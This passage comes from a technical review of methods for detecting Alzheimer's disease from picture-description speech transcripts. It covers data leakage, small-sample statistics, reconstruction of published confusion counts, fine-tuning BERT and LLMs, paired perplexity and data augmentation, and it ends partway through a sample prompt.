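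*Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training* (2026) cuts the Lu recordings into clips of up to a minute, which gives 74 samples from about 55 people. Clips from one person belong in the same part of the data. A test should also combine each person's clips into one prediction, as *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) does before computing its main results.

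Splitting one dataset by speaker doesn't prevent overlap with a second dataset that contains the same people. The November review counts training on ADReSS and testing on ADReSSo as a test across corpora, but the organisers took both datasets from the Pitt corpus. ADReSS has 156 speakers and ADReSSo has 237. If all of them are among the 292 people with labelled Cookie Theft transcripts, at least 101 people are in both datasets.

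A large language model's pretraining text may already include the test transcripts, and no way of splitting the data can prevent this leakage. The review notes this risk for Pitt and ADReSS. The risk is lower than for an open benchmark because DementiaBank requires a password and forbids members to repost its files. But papers print sample transcripts, as Su and colleagues (2026) do in their appendix. A partial check is to give the model the first half of a transcript and see whether it produces the second half word for word.

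### Choosing settings without the test set

Any choice based on test scores, such as a prompt, a number of training passes or a threshold, also leaks information. Suppose a researcher tries 30 prompts that would each be right 80% of the time on a very large group, and the prompts' mistakes are unrelated. On 48 people, the best of the 30 would score about 91% on average. Real prompts for the same model make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller but would not disappear.

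Su and colleagues (2025) tested 30 pairs of label words on the 48 ADReSS test speakers, because their LLM's answers varied a great deal depending on the words it had to choose between. "Good" and "Bad" worked best, and their headline accuracy of 93.75% uses that pair. That figure is partly a result of selecting on the test set if they chose the pair from this comparison, but not if they had fixed it beforehand.

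The standard protection is a validation set. Taherinezhad and colleagues set aside 50 of the 166 ADReSSo training speakers as theirs. For each open-weight model they fine-tuned, they used this set to compare up to 351 versions, covering 27 combinations of LoRA settings and between 1 and 13 passes through the data. They tested only the best one on the 71 test speakers. But a validation set of 50 people is a rough guide. Llama 3.2 3B reached an F1 of 0.78 on the validation set when explanations written by a larger model were added to its examples. On the test set, its best F1 from single answers with explanations was 0.66, using explanations it had written itself. A majority vote over five answers, with the larger model's explanations, reached 0.72.

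Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. The researcher divides the speakers into, say, five groups called folds, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test fold once. Choosing settings by their cross-validation score and then reporting that same score would bring the selection problem back. Nested cross-validation avoids this with a second loop inside the first:

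1. Set aside one outer fold of speakers.
2. Divide the remaining speakers into inner folds and use them to compare all the settings.
3. Retrain with the best settings on all the remaining speakers, and score the result on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for the other outer folds and combine the results.

The final score applies to the whole procedure, since each outer fold may end up with different settings. With five outer folds, four inner folds and 27 settings, the procedure trains 545 models. This takes little computation with word counts, a manageable amount with BERT and a lot with a large LLM. The Parkinson's study used a version that needs less computation. In each outer fold, it held out a single validation set of about 20% of the training speakers and used it to choose the model, the stopping point and the threshold.

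Anything the program learns from the data belongs inside the cross-validation loop, including the vocabulary of a word-count model and the choice of features. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, point out that selecting features on the training and test data together makes the later score too high, especially with few samples. *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (2026) includes a check for such leaks, which shuffles the training labels before feature selection and then trains as usual. Shuffling removes any real link between speech and diagnosis, so accuracy on a balanced test set should be about 50%. If it is clearly higher over many shuffles, there is a leak.

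Neural networks also give different results from one training run to the next, because the program sets some starting weights and the order of the examples at random. The random seed determines these choices, so researchers should train with several seeds and report the mean. *Exploring Deep Transfer Learning Techniques for Alzheimer's Dementia Detection* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reports both the mean of five runs and the best result at any point in those runs. For a sound-recognition network trained from scratch, the mean accuracy was 53.8%, barely better than guessing, while the best was 79.2%, which on its own would have suggested that the network worked.

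The difference is smaller in Su and colleagues (2026), whose method averaged 85.8% on the ADReSS test set over ten runs and reached 89.6% in its best run. They use the best run when they compare their method with fine-tuned models.

Variation between seeds is only part of the uncertainty. Taherinezhad and colleagues report an F1 of 0.81 for the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.01. That interval comes from five seeds on the same 71 people, so it doesn't reflect how much the score would change with 71 different people. In their error analysis, the model classified 58 of the 71 correctly (82%), and the choice of people alone makes that figure uncertain by about nine points either way.

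### How much 48 people can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with a test result. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If a system is right for a share p of n people, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 39 correct out of 48, p is 0.8125 and the formula gives 0.789 ± 0.109, or about 68% to 90%. The interval's midpoint is slightly below the measured accuracy because the formula pulls results towards one half.

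| Result | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 39 of 48 people | 81.3% | 68% to 90% |
| 43 of 48 people | 89.6% | 78% to 95% |
| 44 of 48 people | 91.7% | 80% to 97% |
| 45 of 48 people | 93.8% | 83% to 98% |
| 58 of 71 people | 81.7% | 71% to 89% |
| 21 of 24 patients (sensitivity) | 87.5% | 69% to 96% |

The formula assumes that each answer comes from a different person. Madden and colleagues' test set has 97 transcripts from only 59 people, but the ±0.03 they report for their 92% accuracy is about what the formula gives for 97 separate people. A better method is to draw 59 people at random with replacement from the test set, recompute the accuracy, repeat this many times and report the spread. The same classifier scored only 79% on the development set, another random group of 59 people from the same corpus. This 13-point gap shows how much the accuracy depends on who is in the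 test set.

Small differences in accuracy between systems mean very little on a test of this size. Su and colleagues (2025) report 93.75% for their method and 91.66% for the best competing one, which is 45 correct answers against 44. Both methods found 21 of the 24 patients, but the competing one raised one more false alarm.

Researchers can compare two systems on the same people with McNemar's test, which uses only the people whom exactly one system classified correctly. If all of these disagreements favour the same system, at least six are needed to reach the usual 5% significance level. If two systems disagree on 15% of people and one is truly five percentage points more accurate, the test needs about 470 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

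Sensitivity needs its own calculation, because only the patients count towards it. The number of patients needed to estimate a share p to within d is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

Estimating a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points takes 196 patients, eight times as many as the ADReSS test set has. Estimating specificity takes about as many controls. In a group where 11% of people have AD, a researcher would have to test nearly 1,800 people to find 196 patients. With a margin of 10 points, the number falls to 49 patients, still twice as many as in the ADReSS test set.

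Many groups have reported scores on the same 48 people since 2020. *Deep learning-based speech analysis for Alzheimer's disease detection* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists accuracies of 90%, 89.6% and 89.58% for three of the top teams in the ADReSS challenge. All three figures are 43 correct out of 48, rounded differently.

When many groups use the same test set, some will score well by luck. If 100 groups each built a system with a true accuracy of 80%, about six would get 43 or more of the 48 transcripts right by chance. Later researchers also start from the methods that scored well, so their choices depend on these 48 people even if they never look at the labels. A method that beats the record by one or two transcripts needs testing on other people before anyone can call it better.

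### Rebuilding the counts in two papers

The four counts behind a set of percentages sometimes reveal problems that are hard to see in the percentages themselves. The two papers by Su and colleagues are good for practice because they report several measures on three test sets: the 48 ADReSS test speakers, 42 Lu speakers and 549 Pitt transcripts. Both papers take their labelled examples from the 108 ADReSS training speakers, mainly to put in an LLM's prompt.

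On Pitt, the 2025 method has an accuracy of 80.51%, a precision of 94.61% and a recall (sensitivity) of 68.95%. These scores fit 306 positives among the 549 transcripts. Finding 211 of the 306 gives a recall of 68.95%, and 12 false positives give a precision of 94.6% (211 / 223). That leaves 231 true negatives, so 442 of the 549 answers are correct, which matches the reported accuracy. If 243 transcripts were positive, a recall of 68.95% would be impossible, because finding 167 of them gives 68.72% and finding 168 gives 69.14%.

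| Method and test set | Positives found | Positives missed | False positives | True negatives | Total positives | Total negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, ADReSS test | 21 | 3 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2025, Lu | 24 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025, Pitt | 211 | 95 | 12 | 231 | 306 | 243 |
| 2026 (best run), ADReSS test | 22 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 24 | 24 |
| 2026 (best run), Lu | 25 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 15 |
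| 2026 (best run), Pitt | 234 | 72 | 36 | 207 | 306 | 243 |

The results therefore fit 306 positives in Pitt and 27 in Lu. But the 2026 paper gives those as the numbers of controls, with 243 AD transcripts in Pitt and 15 people with AD in Lu.

Su and colleagues (2026) most likely swapped the two groups when describing the Pitt data, without affecting the results. *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training* counts 306 AD and 243 control samples, and Madden and colleagues' three sets add up to 305 and 244. Sun and colleagues count 89 men and 154 women among the Pitt control transcripts, the same numbers that Su and colleagues give for AD. Su and colleagues also give the AD group a mean age of 64.9 and the controls 71.4, although Pitt's patients are older than its controls. In their error analysis, they define a false negative as a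 person with AD classified as healthy and count 72 in the best run, the same number as in the rebuilt table.

Alternatively, the description may be right and the program may have treated controls as the positive class, which would make the reported recall specificity. This is much less likely because it would contradict every other count of Pitt.

Lu is harder to settle because TalkBank and Madden and colleagues give nearly opposite counts for it. Swapping the two groups would give 27 people with AD and 15 controls, close to TalkBank's figures. Sun and colleagues also list 27 AD recordings, but with 29 controls. Madden and colleagues' count instead supports the 2026 paper's description. If the 27 positives were really controls and the program had labelled them as AD by mistake, the 2025 method would have called 24 of 27 healthy people ill and 13 of 15 patients healthy. Such a consistent reversal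 would be very odd for a method that works on the other two test sets. A different release of the corpus or a misread label file could also explain the conflict. Publishing the file names with their labels could resolve it.

The 2026 error analysis also lists 32 Lu speakers, and calculates an error rate of 21.88% from 7 errors. But in the paper's comparison with fine-tuned models, the best run has an accuracy of 83.33% on Lu, which is 7 errors among 42 people. The 32 is probably a typo that carried over into the percentages.

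The overlap between the datasets matters more than any of these labels. ADReSS comes from Pitt, so the 108 training transcripts should be among the 549 test transcripts, a fifth of the total. The test also includes transcripts from the same speakers' other visits. If these speakers returned as often as the average participant, roughly 200 test transcripts come from people who also supplied training examples. Su and colleagues (2026) state that the training and test data don't overlap. That is true of ADReSS's own training and test sets, and they may have meant only those, or they may have treated Pitt as a separate corpus because DementiaBank distributes it separately. They can't have removed the shared transcripts before the test, because the rebuilt counts add up to 549.

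How much the overlap raised the scores depends on the method. A fine-tuned model often classifies its own training examples almost perfectly. The BERT classifier with max pooling got 423 of the 549 Pitt transcripts right, or 77%. If it got all 108 training transcripts right, it got 315 of the other 441 right, or 71%. The same calculation reduces the 2025 method's accuracy from 81% to 76%. These estimates assume an extreme case, and they leave out any help from training on the same speakers' other visits.

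Prompting with examples can leak the correct labels more directly. Several of the methods search the training set for the examples most similar to the new transcript, and if that transcript is also in the training set, the closest match is an exact copy with the correct label. The 2026 results suggest this had little effect. With one example from each class, choosing the most similar examples instead of random ones raised accuracy on Pitt only from 63.3% to 64.3%. If the LLM had copied the correct label for all 108 transcripts that were also in the training set, the gain would have been about seven points. The program may have skipped identical transcripts, or the LLM may not have used the match.

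The overlap may therefore have helped the fine-tuned competitors more than the new methods, so correcting it could widen the lead that Su and colleagues report. The code for the 2026 method is public, so anyone with access to DementiaBank can match the ADReSS transcripts to Pitt, remove every visit by those speakers and rerun the test.

### Published accuracy falls as studies get larger

Errors like these should affect small studies most, and the published results fit that expectation. Berisha and colleagues combined three systematic reviews, which together covered 77 studies that used speech to separate healthy people from people with AD or another cognitive impairment. They found usable figures for 59 classifiers and fitted a line to them:

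accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size) − 0.09 if the patients had an impairment other than AD.

The 0.04 coefficient has a standard error of 0.01, so the downward slope is unlikely to be due to chance. If the logarithm is natural, as it usually is in statistical software, the formula predicts an accuracy of 86% for an AD study with 50 samples and 77% for one with 500.

More training data should improve a classifier or leave it unchanged, so reported accuracy should not fall as studies get larger. Berisha and colleagues suggest two causes for the decline. One is overfitting, which includes selecting features on all the data and reusing the same dataset across studies. The other is publication bias. Small test sets give more variable results, and if mainly the high ones appear in journals, small studies will look better on average even when every group follows good practice.

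The data can't separate these causes, and there may be others. Larger studies may recruit more varied patients, who are harder to classify. Berisha and colleagues also used only the best speech model from each paper, which favours lucky results in small studies.

The pattern also appears outside speech research. Berisha and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200 brain-imaging studies, covering AD, schizophrenia, depression and other conditions, in which reported accuracy also fell as samples grew. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2025), a newer paper from the same group, again finds a negative association between sample size and reported accuracy, in machine-learning studies more broadly. It models how overfitting and publication bias change published accuracy, and uses the model to estimate a more realistic accuracy.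 Since the two papers share an author and an explanation, the second is not an independent replication for AD speech. An updated analysis that includes the LLM studies of the past few years would be more informative.

In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies that used machine learning to detect mental disorders from recordings. They found recurring problems likely to inflate the results, including data leakage and reliance on a single random seed.

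For studies with only tens of participants, Berisha and colleagues recommend building measures of specific speech changes, such as talking around a missing word, instead of training a classifier on diagnoses. Researchers can check these measures against the recordings and develop them partly on healthy speakers, who are much easier to recruit.

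## Training classifiers on about a hundred labelled transcripts

Almost any classifier can memorise the 108 training transcripts of ADReSS or the 166 recordings of ADReSSo. A linear classifier with at least as many features as training transcripts can nearly always fit every label, even random ones. BERT represents a transcript as 768 numbers and a word-count system uses thousands, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that a model has found signs of AD.

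The usual protection is regularisation, a penalty for large weights. Regularised logistic regression chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ log(1 + e^(−yz)) + λ × Σ w²,

where y is +1 for an AD transcript and −1 for a control, and z is the transcript's weighted total. The first sum grows when the model is wrong or unsure about a training transcript, and the second grows with the weights. With a large enough λ, a rare word that happens to occur in two AD transcripts gets only a tiny weight. The researcher chooses λ on the inner folds of a nested cross-validation.

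### Word counts and hand-made measures

Simple word counts work surprisingly well. Samanta (2026), in *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, transcribed the 166 ADReSSo training recordings with Whisper and computed weighted counts (TF-IDF) of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Over five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.85 and a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 77.6%. A linear support vector machine had a balanced accuracy of 78.5%. Scores for single folds had a standard deviation of about 7 points, roughly what chance produces when each fold tests 33 people.

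The weights of such a model are easy to read. In Samanta's model, "window", "sink", "overflowing" and "reaching" count towards a control label, while "okay", "happening", "tell" and the pairs "tell going" and "going picture" count towards AD. The AD terms probably come from the examiner, since removing the common words from "Please tell me everything you see going on in this picture" leaves "tell going picture". Samanta describes no step that separates the two speakers. Everyone hears the instruction, but it makes up a larger share of a short transcript, so part of the 78% may be due to the examiner's words.

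Hand-made transcripts also need cleaning. Kurdi (2026), in *Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease*, removed 3,374 words of investigator speech from 143 of the 156 ADReSS transcripts before analysing them.

*Forgotten Words* (2026) uses TF-IDF with logistic regression to test how well the words alone, without grammar or word order, predict the diagnosis. The marks that transcribers add can also raise a classifier's score. Xiao, Christensen and Goetze (2025), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models*, reran a strong system from the ADReSS competition that counts four-character sequences and classifies with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It averaged 86.3% on the 48 test speakers with the transcribers' marks and 82.8% without them. On a separate test of 98 Pitt transcripts, also without marks, it averaged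 75.8%.

Researchers can also compute measures based on what clinicians know about AD, instead of counting words. Kurdi computed 48 measures of word structure, such as the share of words with suffixes and the use of past and present tense. Kurdi then tested 1,344 combinations of seven classifiers, four ways of ranking the measures and every possible number of top-ranked measures. The best combination had a macro-F1 of 0.85 on the ADReSS test set. When cross-validation on the training speakers chose the model instead, from a slightly larger set of measures, the test score was 0.62. On 48 people, those scores correspond to roughly 41 and 30 correct answers. The 0.62 may be low by chance, since random forests using these measures had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84 in cross-validation. But the 0.85 clearly comes from choosing the model by its test score, and Kurdi calls it an optimistic upper bound.

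Zolnour, Azadmaleki and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in *LLMCARE*, although they chose nothing on the test set. They fed 110 measures of vocabulary, grammar, repetition and word categories into a small neural network. Its F1 was 81% on the 50 validation speakers, whom they had used to decide when to stop training, and 66% on the 71 ADReSSo test speakers. BERT scored 79% on the validation set and 83% on the test set, so the test speakers weren't simply harder to classify.

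### Frozen embeddings, BERT and T5

Using BERT takes the least computation when its weights are left frozen. The researcher runs each transcript through the model once, saves the resulting vector (its embedding) and trains logistic regression on the vectors, which means fitting only 769 weights. Pérez-Toro and colleagues used a classifier of this kind on the participants' words in ADReSSo and got 78.3%, level with the result from Samanta's word counts on the same recordings. Although the frozen model can't overfit, the classifier can, because its 768 features outnumber the transcripts.

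Zolnour and colleagues tested ten BERT-style models in three ways: frozen, with only the last layer trained, and with every layer trained. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. BERT did best when only its last layer was trained. Training every layer often lowered the score, most clearly for RoBERTa and XLNet, two later relatives of BERT. This was probably because the models memorised the 116 training transcripts. Models pretrained on medical text did worse than general ones, perhaps because clinical notes contain few of the hesitations and restarts of ordinary speech.

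Fine-tuned BERT performs similarly on sound tests. On ADReSS, Kurdi's version averaged a macro-F1 of 0.80 over five seeds, and Su and colleagues' two versions were 81% accurate. *Reasoning-Based Approach with Chain-of-Thought for Alzheimer's Detection* (2025) lists an earlier fine-tuned BERT at 83.3% accuracy, or 40 of the 48 test speakers. On ADReSSo, Zolnour and colleagues' BERT had an F1 of 0.83 (standard deviation 0.04 between seeds) and an AUC of 0.90.

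*DECT* (Mo, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compared seven fine-tuned models on ADReSSo recordings. The smaller version of BERT averaged 78.6% and the large version of RoBERTa 85.7%. The paper doesn't give the size of its test set, but the percentages fit 42 people, about a quarter of the 166 labelled recordings. The gap between the two models would then be three people.

T5 reads a text and writes its answer as text. Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.92 for it on Pitt, but tasks that only the patients did almost certainly raised that result. The figure also comes from a single run, on a split that they describe as balanced by diagnosis but not as separated by speaker. Mo and colleagues' FLAN-T5, a T5 with extra training in following instructions, averaged 75.2%, below the smaller BERT. These results don't suggest that T5 is the better choice for a hundred transcripts.

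### Fine-tuning a large language model with LoRA

In full, LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α / r) × BA,

where r is the rank and α is a scaling factor, often set to twice the rank. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. Whatever the input, the change to the layer's output can only point in r directions, 64 of them at rank 64, out of the thousands available.

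LoRA protects against memorising less than its name suggests, although Taherinezhad and colleagues chose it partly for that protection. Zolnour and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 64 to every linear layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which means training about 168 million parameters. That is more than BERT has in total, and ample to memorise 116 labels. In practice, the protection comes mostly from dropout, which randomly switches off part of the added matrices during training, and from stopping training at the right moment.

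To classify a transcript after label-token training, where the model's next word is the label, the program reads the raw scores, or logits, of the two label words and turns them into a probability:

P(AD) = e^(logit of "AD") / (e^(logit of "AD") + e^(logit of "Healthy")).

This fails if the program reads scores that don't correspond to the labels. For example, a model may split "Healthy" into pieces, and the program may read the score of the wrong piece. Taherinezhad and colleagues suspect this kind of mismatch in MedAlpaca, whose F1 of 0.06 corresponds to finding about one of the 35 patients.

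A classification head doesn't need label words, but it adds weights that start out random. Taherinezhad and colleagues describe a head whose input is as long as the model's vocabulary (about 128,000 entries for Llama 3) and whose first layer has 512 units. That layer alone would have about 66 million new weights.

The results below are for the 71 ADReSSo test speakers. F1 scores are averages over five seeds, and AUCs come from each model's best configuration.

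| Model | F1, label token | AUC, label token | F1, classification head | AUC, classification head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.87 | Not possible | Not possible |

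Label-token training gives a higher F1 than the classification head for four of the five open models. For Llama 70B and Ministral, though, the classification head ranks people at least as well by AUC, so some of its lower F1 may come from a badly placed threshold. Size doesn't help, as the model with 3 billion weights does as well as the one with 70 billion.

The classification-head scores also differ considerably between the preprint and the published version of the study. The preprint, *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), gives an F1 of 0.66 for Ministral and 0.73 for Llama 70B, while the published averages are 0.74 and 0.79.

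In Zolnour and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 0.83 and an AUC of 0.90 on the same test speakers. LoRA on these LLMs from 2023 and 2024 therefore only matched BERT, which dates from 2018. Newer LLMs may do better, but the experiments didn't include any.

### Why the same model failed in another laboratory

Su and colleagues (2025) also tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA and got much worse results. With a classification head, the model was right for 29 of the 48 ADReSS test speakers (60%), because it classified all 24 patients but also 19 of the 24 controls as having AD. With text generation it was right for only 20, below the 24 expected by chance. They conclude that this kind of tuning can't capture the subtle cues of AD.

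| | Su and colleagues (2025) | Taherinezhad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Training speakers | 108 from ADReSS | 116 from ADReSSo, plus 50 for validation |
| Transcripts | Made by hand | Amazon's speech recogniser, examiner removed |
| LoRA settings | Not reported | Rank 64, dropout 0.1, 12 passes, chosen on the validation speakers |
| Random seeds | Not reported | Five |
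| Test speakers | 48 | 71 |
| Classification head | F1 0.72, accuracy 60% | F1 0.80 |
| Label as text | F1 0.48, accuracy 42% | F1 0.81, accuracy 82% in the error analysis |

F1 scores understate the gap, because a program that always answers "AD" has an F1 of 0.67 on ADReSS. The accuracies are 60% on 48 people and 82% on 71, and chance would produce a difference this large about once in a hundred tries. The data can't explain the gap either, because both test sets come from Pitt, the training sets are nearly the same size, and hand-made transcripts should make the task easier.

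The failed model's results on Pitt suggest that it failed because it had learned hardly anything from its training data. Su and colleagues tested it on 549 Pitt transcripts, which should include the 108 it was trained on. With the classification head, it correctly identified only 20 of the 243 controls. Even if all 20 were training transcripts, it must have got at least 34 of its 54 training controls wrong, whereas a model that had memorised its data would have got them all right. The text-generating version classified 281 of the 549 transcripts correctly. If those included all 108 training transcripts, it was right on only 39% of the rest. That is implausibly low, so this version probably hadn't memorised its training data either.

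The most likely explanations are too few training steps, an unsuitable learning rate or a bug, such as a prompt that differed between training and testing. Taherinezhad and colleagues' settings give about 175 weight updates. The same batch size and three passes through 108 transcripts would give about 40. Su and colleagues don't say how long they trained, so too few steps is only a possible explanation.

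Two other results show that LoRA can work on this task but can also fail depending on the details. Xiao and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B, an LLM of similar size, on the same manual ADReSS transcripts and reached about 86% with a different way of scoring. Zolnour and colleagues' fine-tuned MedAlpaca got an F1 of 0.79 on 71 speakers, while Taherinezhad and colleagues' label-token version got 0.06 on the same speakers. The Zolnour and Taherinezhad papers come from one team at Columbia University, so their good results for Llama 8B (0.81 in both) are not independent.

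The 60% therefore reflects one failed training run. It doesn't show what LoRA or Llama 3.1 8B can do, and it is a poor baseline for Su and colleagues' proposed prompting method.

### Paired perplexity

Paired perplexity replaces the classifier with two copies of a language model. The researcher fine-tunes one on AD transcripts and the other on control transcripts, then checks which copy predicts a new transcript better. The copies learn only to predict the next word, so every word is a training example, and fifty transcripts provide thousands of examples instead of fifty labels.

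Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a transcript of N words, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(w)),

where P(w) is the probability that the model gave to each word after seeing the words before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. Xiao and colleagues scored each transcript with

D = (log PPL_C − log PPL_AD) / log PPL_C,

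where PPL_C comes from the control copy and PPL_AD from the AD copy. If the control copy has a perplexity of 12 and the AD copy 10, D is about 0.07. The AD copy predicted the text better, so a high D points to AD.

They tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA at rank 16 and held back 30% of the training transcripts to decide when to stop, which left about 38 to train each copy. They did the same with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but without LoRA. To measure the effect of chance in training, they repeated everything with 50 random seeds. Besides ADReSS, they used a larger set that they built from other Pitt transcripts, with 228 for training and 98 for testing. This set was balanced by age, sex and education, and no speaker appeared in both parts.

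| System | ADReSS, average of 50 runs | ADReSS, best run | ADReSS, 50 runs combined | Larger Pitt set, average | Larger Pitt set, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B pairs | 86.4% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| GPT-2 pairs | 86.2% | 89.6% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Random forests on characters | 82.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 75.8% | 77.6% |

Xiao and colleagues report an average gain of 3.33% over the earlier GPT-2 method, but the two methods perform equally when both use score D. The combined Mistral result classifies two more people correctly than GPT-2's on ADReSS and three fewer on the larger set. The random forests have the best single run but the lowest average.

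These accuracies are slightly too high because Xiao and colleagues used the test labels to set the threshold, placing it where the share of controls flagged equals the share of patients missed. A clinic would have to fix the threshold in advance. The AUC, which needs no threshold, was 0.93 for Mistral and 0.91 for GPT-2 on ADReSS. *MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection* (2025) lists the choice of threshold, the sensitivity to text cleaning and the need for two separate models as drawbacks of the method.

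An earlier GPT-2 study reported 100% accuracy on Pitt, but it used only people with several transcripts and averaged their scores over visits years apart. Xiao and colleagues got about 85% with one transcript at a time and balanced groups. That is still the most convincing result among these trained systems, since it holds on two test sets and over 50 seeds.

Xiao and colleagues also had the tuned copies describe the Cookie Theft picture and compared their descriptions on 41 language measures. The AD copy's descriptions differed significantly from the control copy's on 30 of the measures, with more hesitation and vaguer words. But perplexity is affected by any difference between the groups' transcripts, including a typist's habits, so the data checks matter just as much for this method.

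### Adding artificial transcripts

If real transcripts are scarce, researchers can create artificial ones, a practice called data augmentation. Older methods swap words for synonyms or delete a few at random, which risks adding or removing the signs the classifier needs. Newer methods use an LLM to write whole transcripts.

Zolnour and colleagues fine-tuned five LLMs to write a Cookie Theft description for a given diagnosis, then added these descriptions to the training data of a classifier that combines BERT with their 110 measures. With twice as many transcripts generated by MedAlpaca as real ones, the test F1 rose from 83.3% to 85.7%. F1 would rise by the same amount if the classifier found 30 of the 35 patients in both cases but raised five false alarms instead of seven. The standard deviation between seeds was 2.2 points, and the AUC rose only from 89.48% to 89.56%.

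Zolnour and colleagues also chose the amount of artificial text using the test set. They tried one to five times the original amount from MedAlpaca and from GPT-4o, and the gain of 2.4 points is the best of those ten results. Three times the original amount lowered the F1 to 81.9% and four times to 80.4%. GPT-4o's transcripts raised the F1 by less than a point at the original amount and lowered it at double. Zolnour and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely the artificial texts resemble real ones. This is plausible, but random variation would produce much the same pattern.

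Mo and colleagues had GPT-4o reduce each transcript to a list of plain statements about the picture, then write a new transcript from the list with signs of AD or of healthy speech, sometimes switching the label. A control's description could become a transcript with hesitations and the label "AD". A classifier trained on such texts partly learns how GPT-4o imitates patients, and the imitation may be more regular than their real speech.

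Adding only these transcripts lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 76.7%, although another comparison in the same paper gives 84.1% for what seems to be the same combination. The full system, which also gives the classifier the lists of statements and of language signs, reached 90.5%. Among 42 people, the improvement from 81.0% to 90.5% is four more correct answers.

Su and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of SPZ, a 2024 method that perturbs training transcripts and mixes parts of them, because they ran it on two sets of very different size. It classified 44 of the 48 ADReSS speakers correctly, five more than the better-balanced of their two plain BERT classifiers. On the 549 Pitt transcripts, it classified 428 correctly, again five more. The 48 ADReSS test transcripts should be among the 549. If so, SPZ gained five correct answers on those 48 and none on the other 501.

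So far, no gain from artificial transcripts clearly exceeds the noise. *Can Large Language Models Imitate Human Speech for Clinical Assessment?* (2026), which turns patients' written stories into imitation speech to help predict cognitive test scores, describes filtering out texts that don't resemble real speech as essential. Two other precautions take little effort. The LLM that writes the transcripts must learn only from each fold's training speakers, or test speakers' phrases will leak into the training data. The comparison should also include a classifier trained for the same number of steps on repeated copies of the real transcripts, since longer training alone can change the score.

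### Which model to run first, and how to spot memorising

The first classifier to try should be logistic regression on TF-IDF features, using only the participant's words and nested cross-validation split by speaker. It runs in seconds on a laptop, and its largest weights reveal any examiner speech or notation left in the transcripts. It should reach 75% to 80% accuracy on ADReSSo. Accuracy above 90% on Pitt is more likely to come from a data leak or from including tasks that only patients completed than from a good model, and accuracy near 50% suggests a bug in the code.

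Fine-tuned BERT, averaged over at least five seeds, is the baseline for a new method to beat. The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same speakers and get a similar number of tuning attempts. A pair of GPT-2 models is a good next step, particularly if the researcher also wants a score that tracks severity. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, D correlated with the MMSE at about −0.7. LoRA on a larger model is worthwhile only if it beats BERT in cross-validation over all the training speakers, because a validation set of 50 is too small to show which is better.

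The clearest sign of memorising is a validation loss that rises while the training loss keeps falling. Xiao and colleagues stopped training GPT-2 after five passes through ADReSS because every measure got worse beyond that point, but they could train for 30 passes on the larger Pitt set. Other signs are a large drop from validation to test, like the 15 points that Zolnour and colleagues' hand-made measures lost, wrong answers with probabilities near 0 or 1 on new speakers, and scores that fall when more layers are trained. Training once on shuffled labels shows how much the model can memorise. If it still reaches 100% on the training set, then reaching 100% with the real labels is not evidence that it has learned to detect the disease.

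A model that hasn't learned often gives almost everyone the same label, which accuracy can hide when one group is much larger. Jiang and colleagues' BERT was 95% accurate on SLaCAD, a corpus with 9 people with AD and 82 controls, but its macro-F1 was 0.49, the score of a program that calls everyone healthy. Giving errors on the smaller group more weight in training raised the macro-F1 of their Llama 1B from 0.46 to 0.63 on that corpus. Before deciding that a method doesn't work, researchers should check for this problem by looking at the accuracy on the training transcripts and the four counts of correct and incorrect labels in each group.

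## Prompting large language models with few or no examples

Researchers can also prompt an LLM to do the task without changing its weights, giving it a few labelled transcripts or none. This is attractive when labelled transcripts are scarce because it requires no training. However, plain prompting has given poor results on picture descriptions, and much of the research is about improving it.

### A typical prompt

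The following is a shortened paraphrase, with invented examples, of the prompt that Su and colleagues (2026) gave to Llama 3.1 8B:

> You have long experience of treating dementia. Each text is one person's description of the "Cookie Theft" picture, which shows a disorderly kitchen. Decide whether the speaker is healthy or has Alzheimer's disease, and give the answer first.
>
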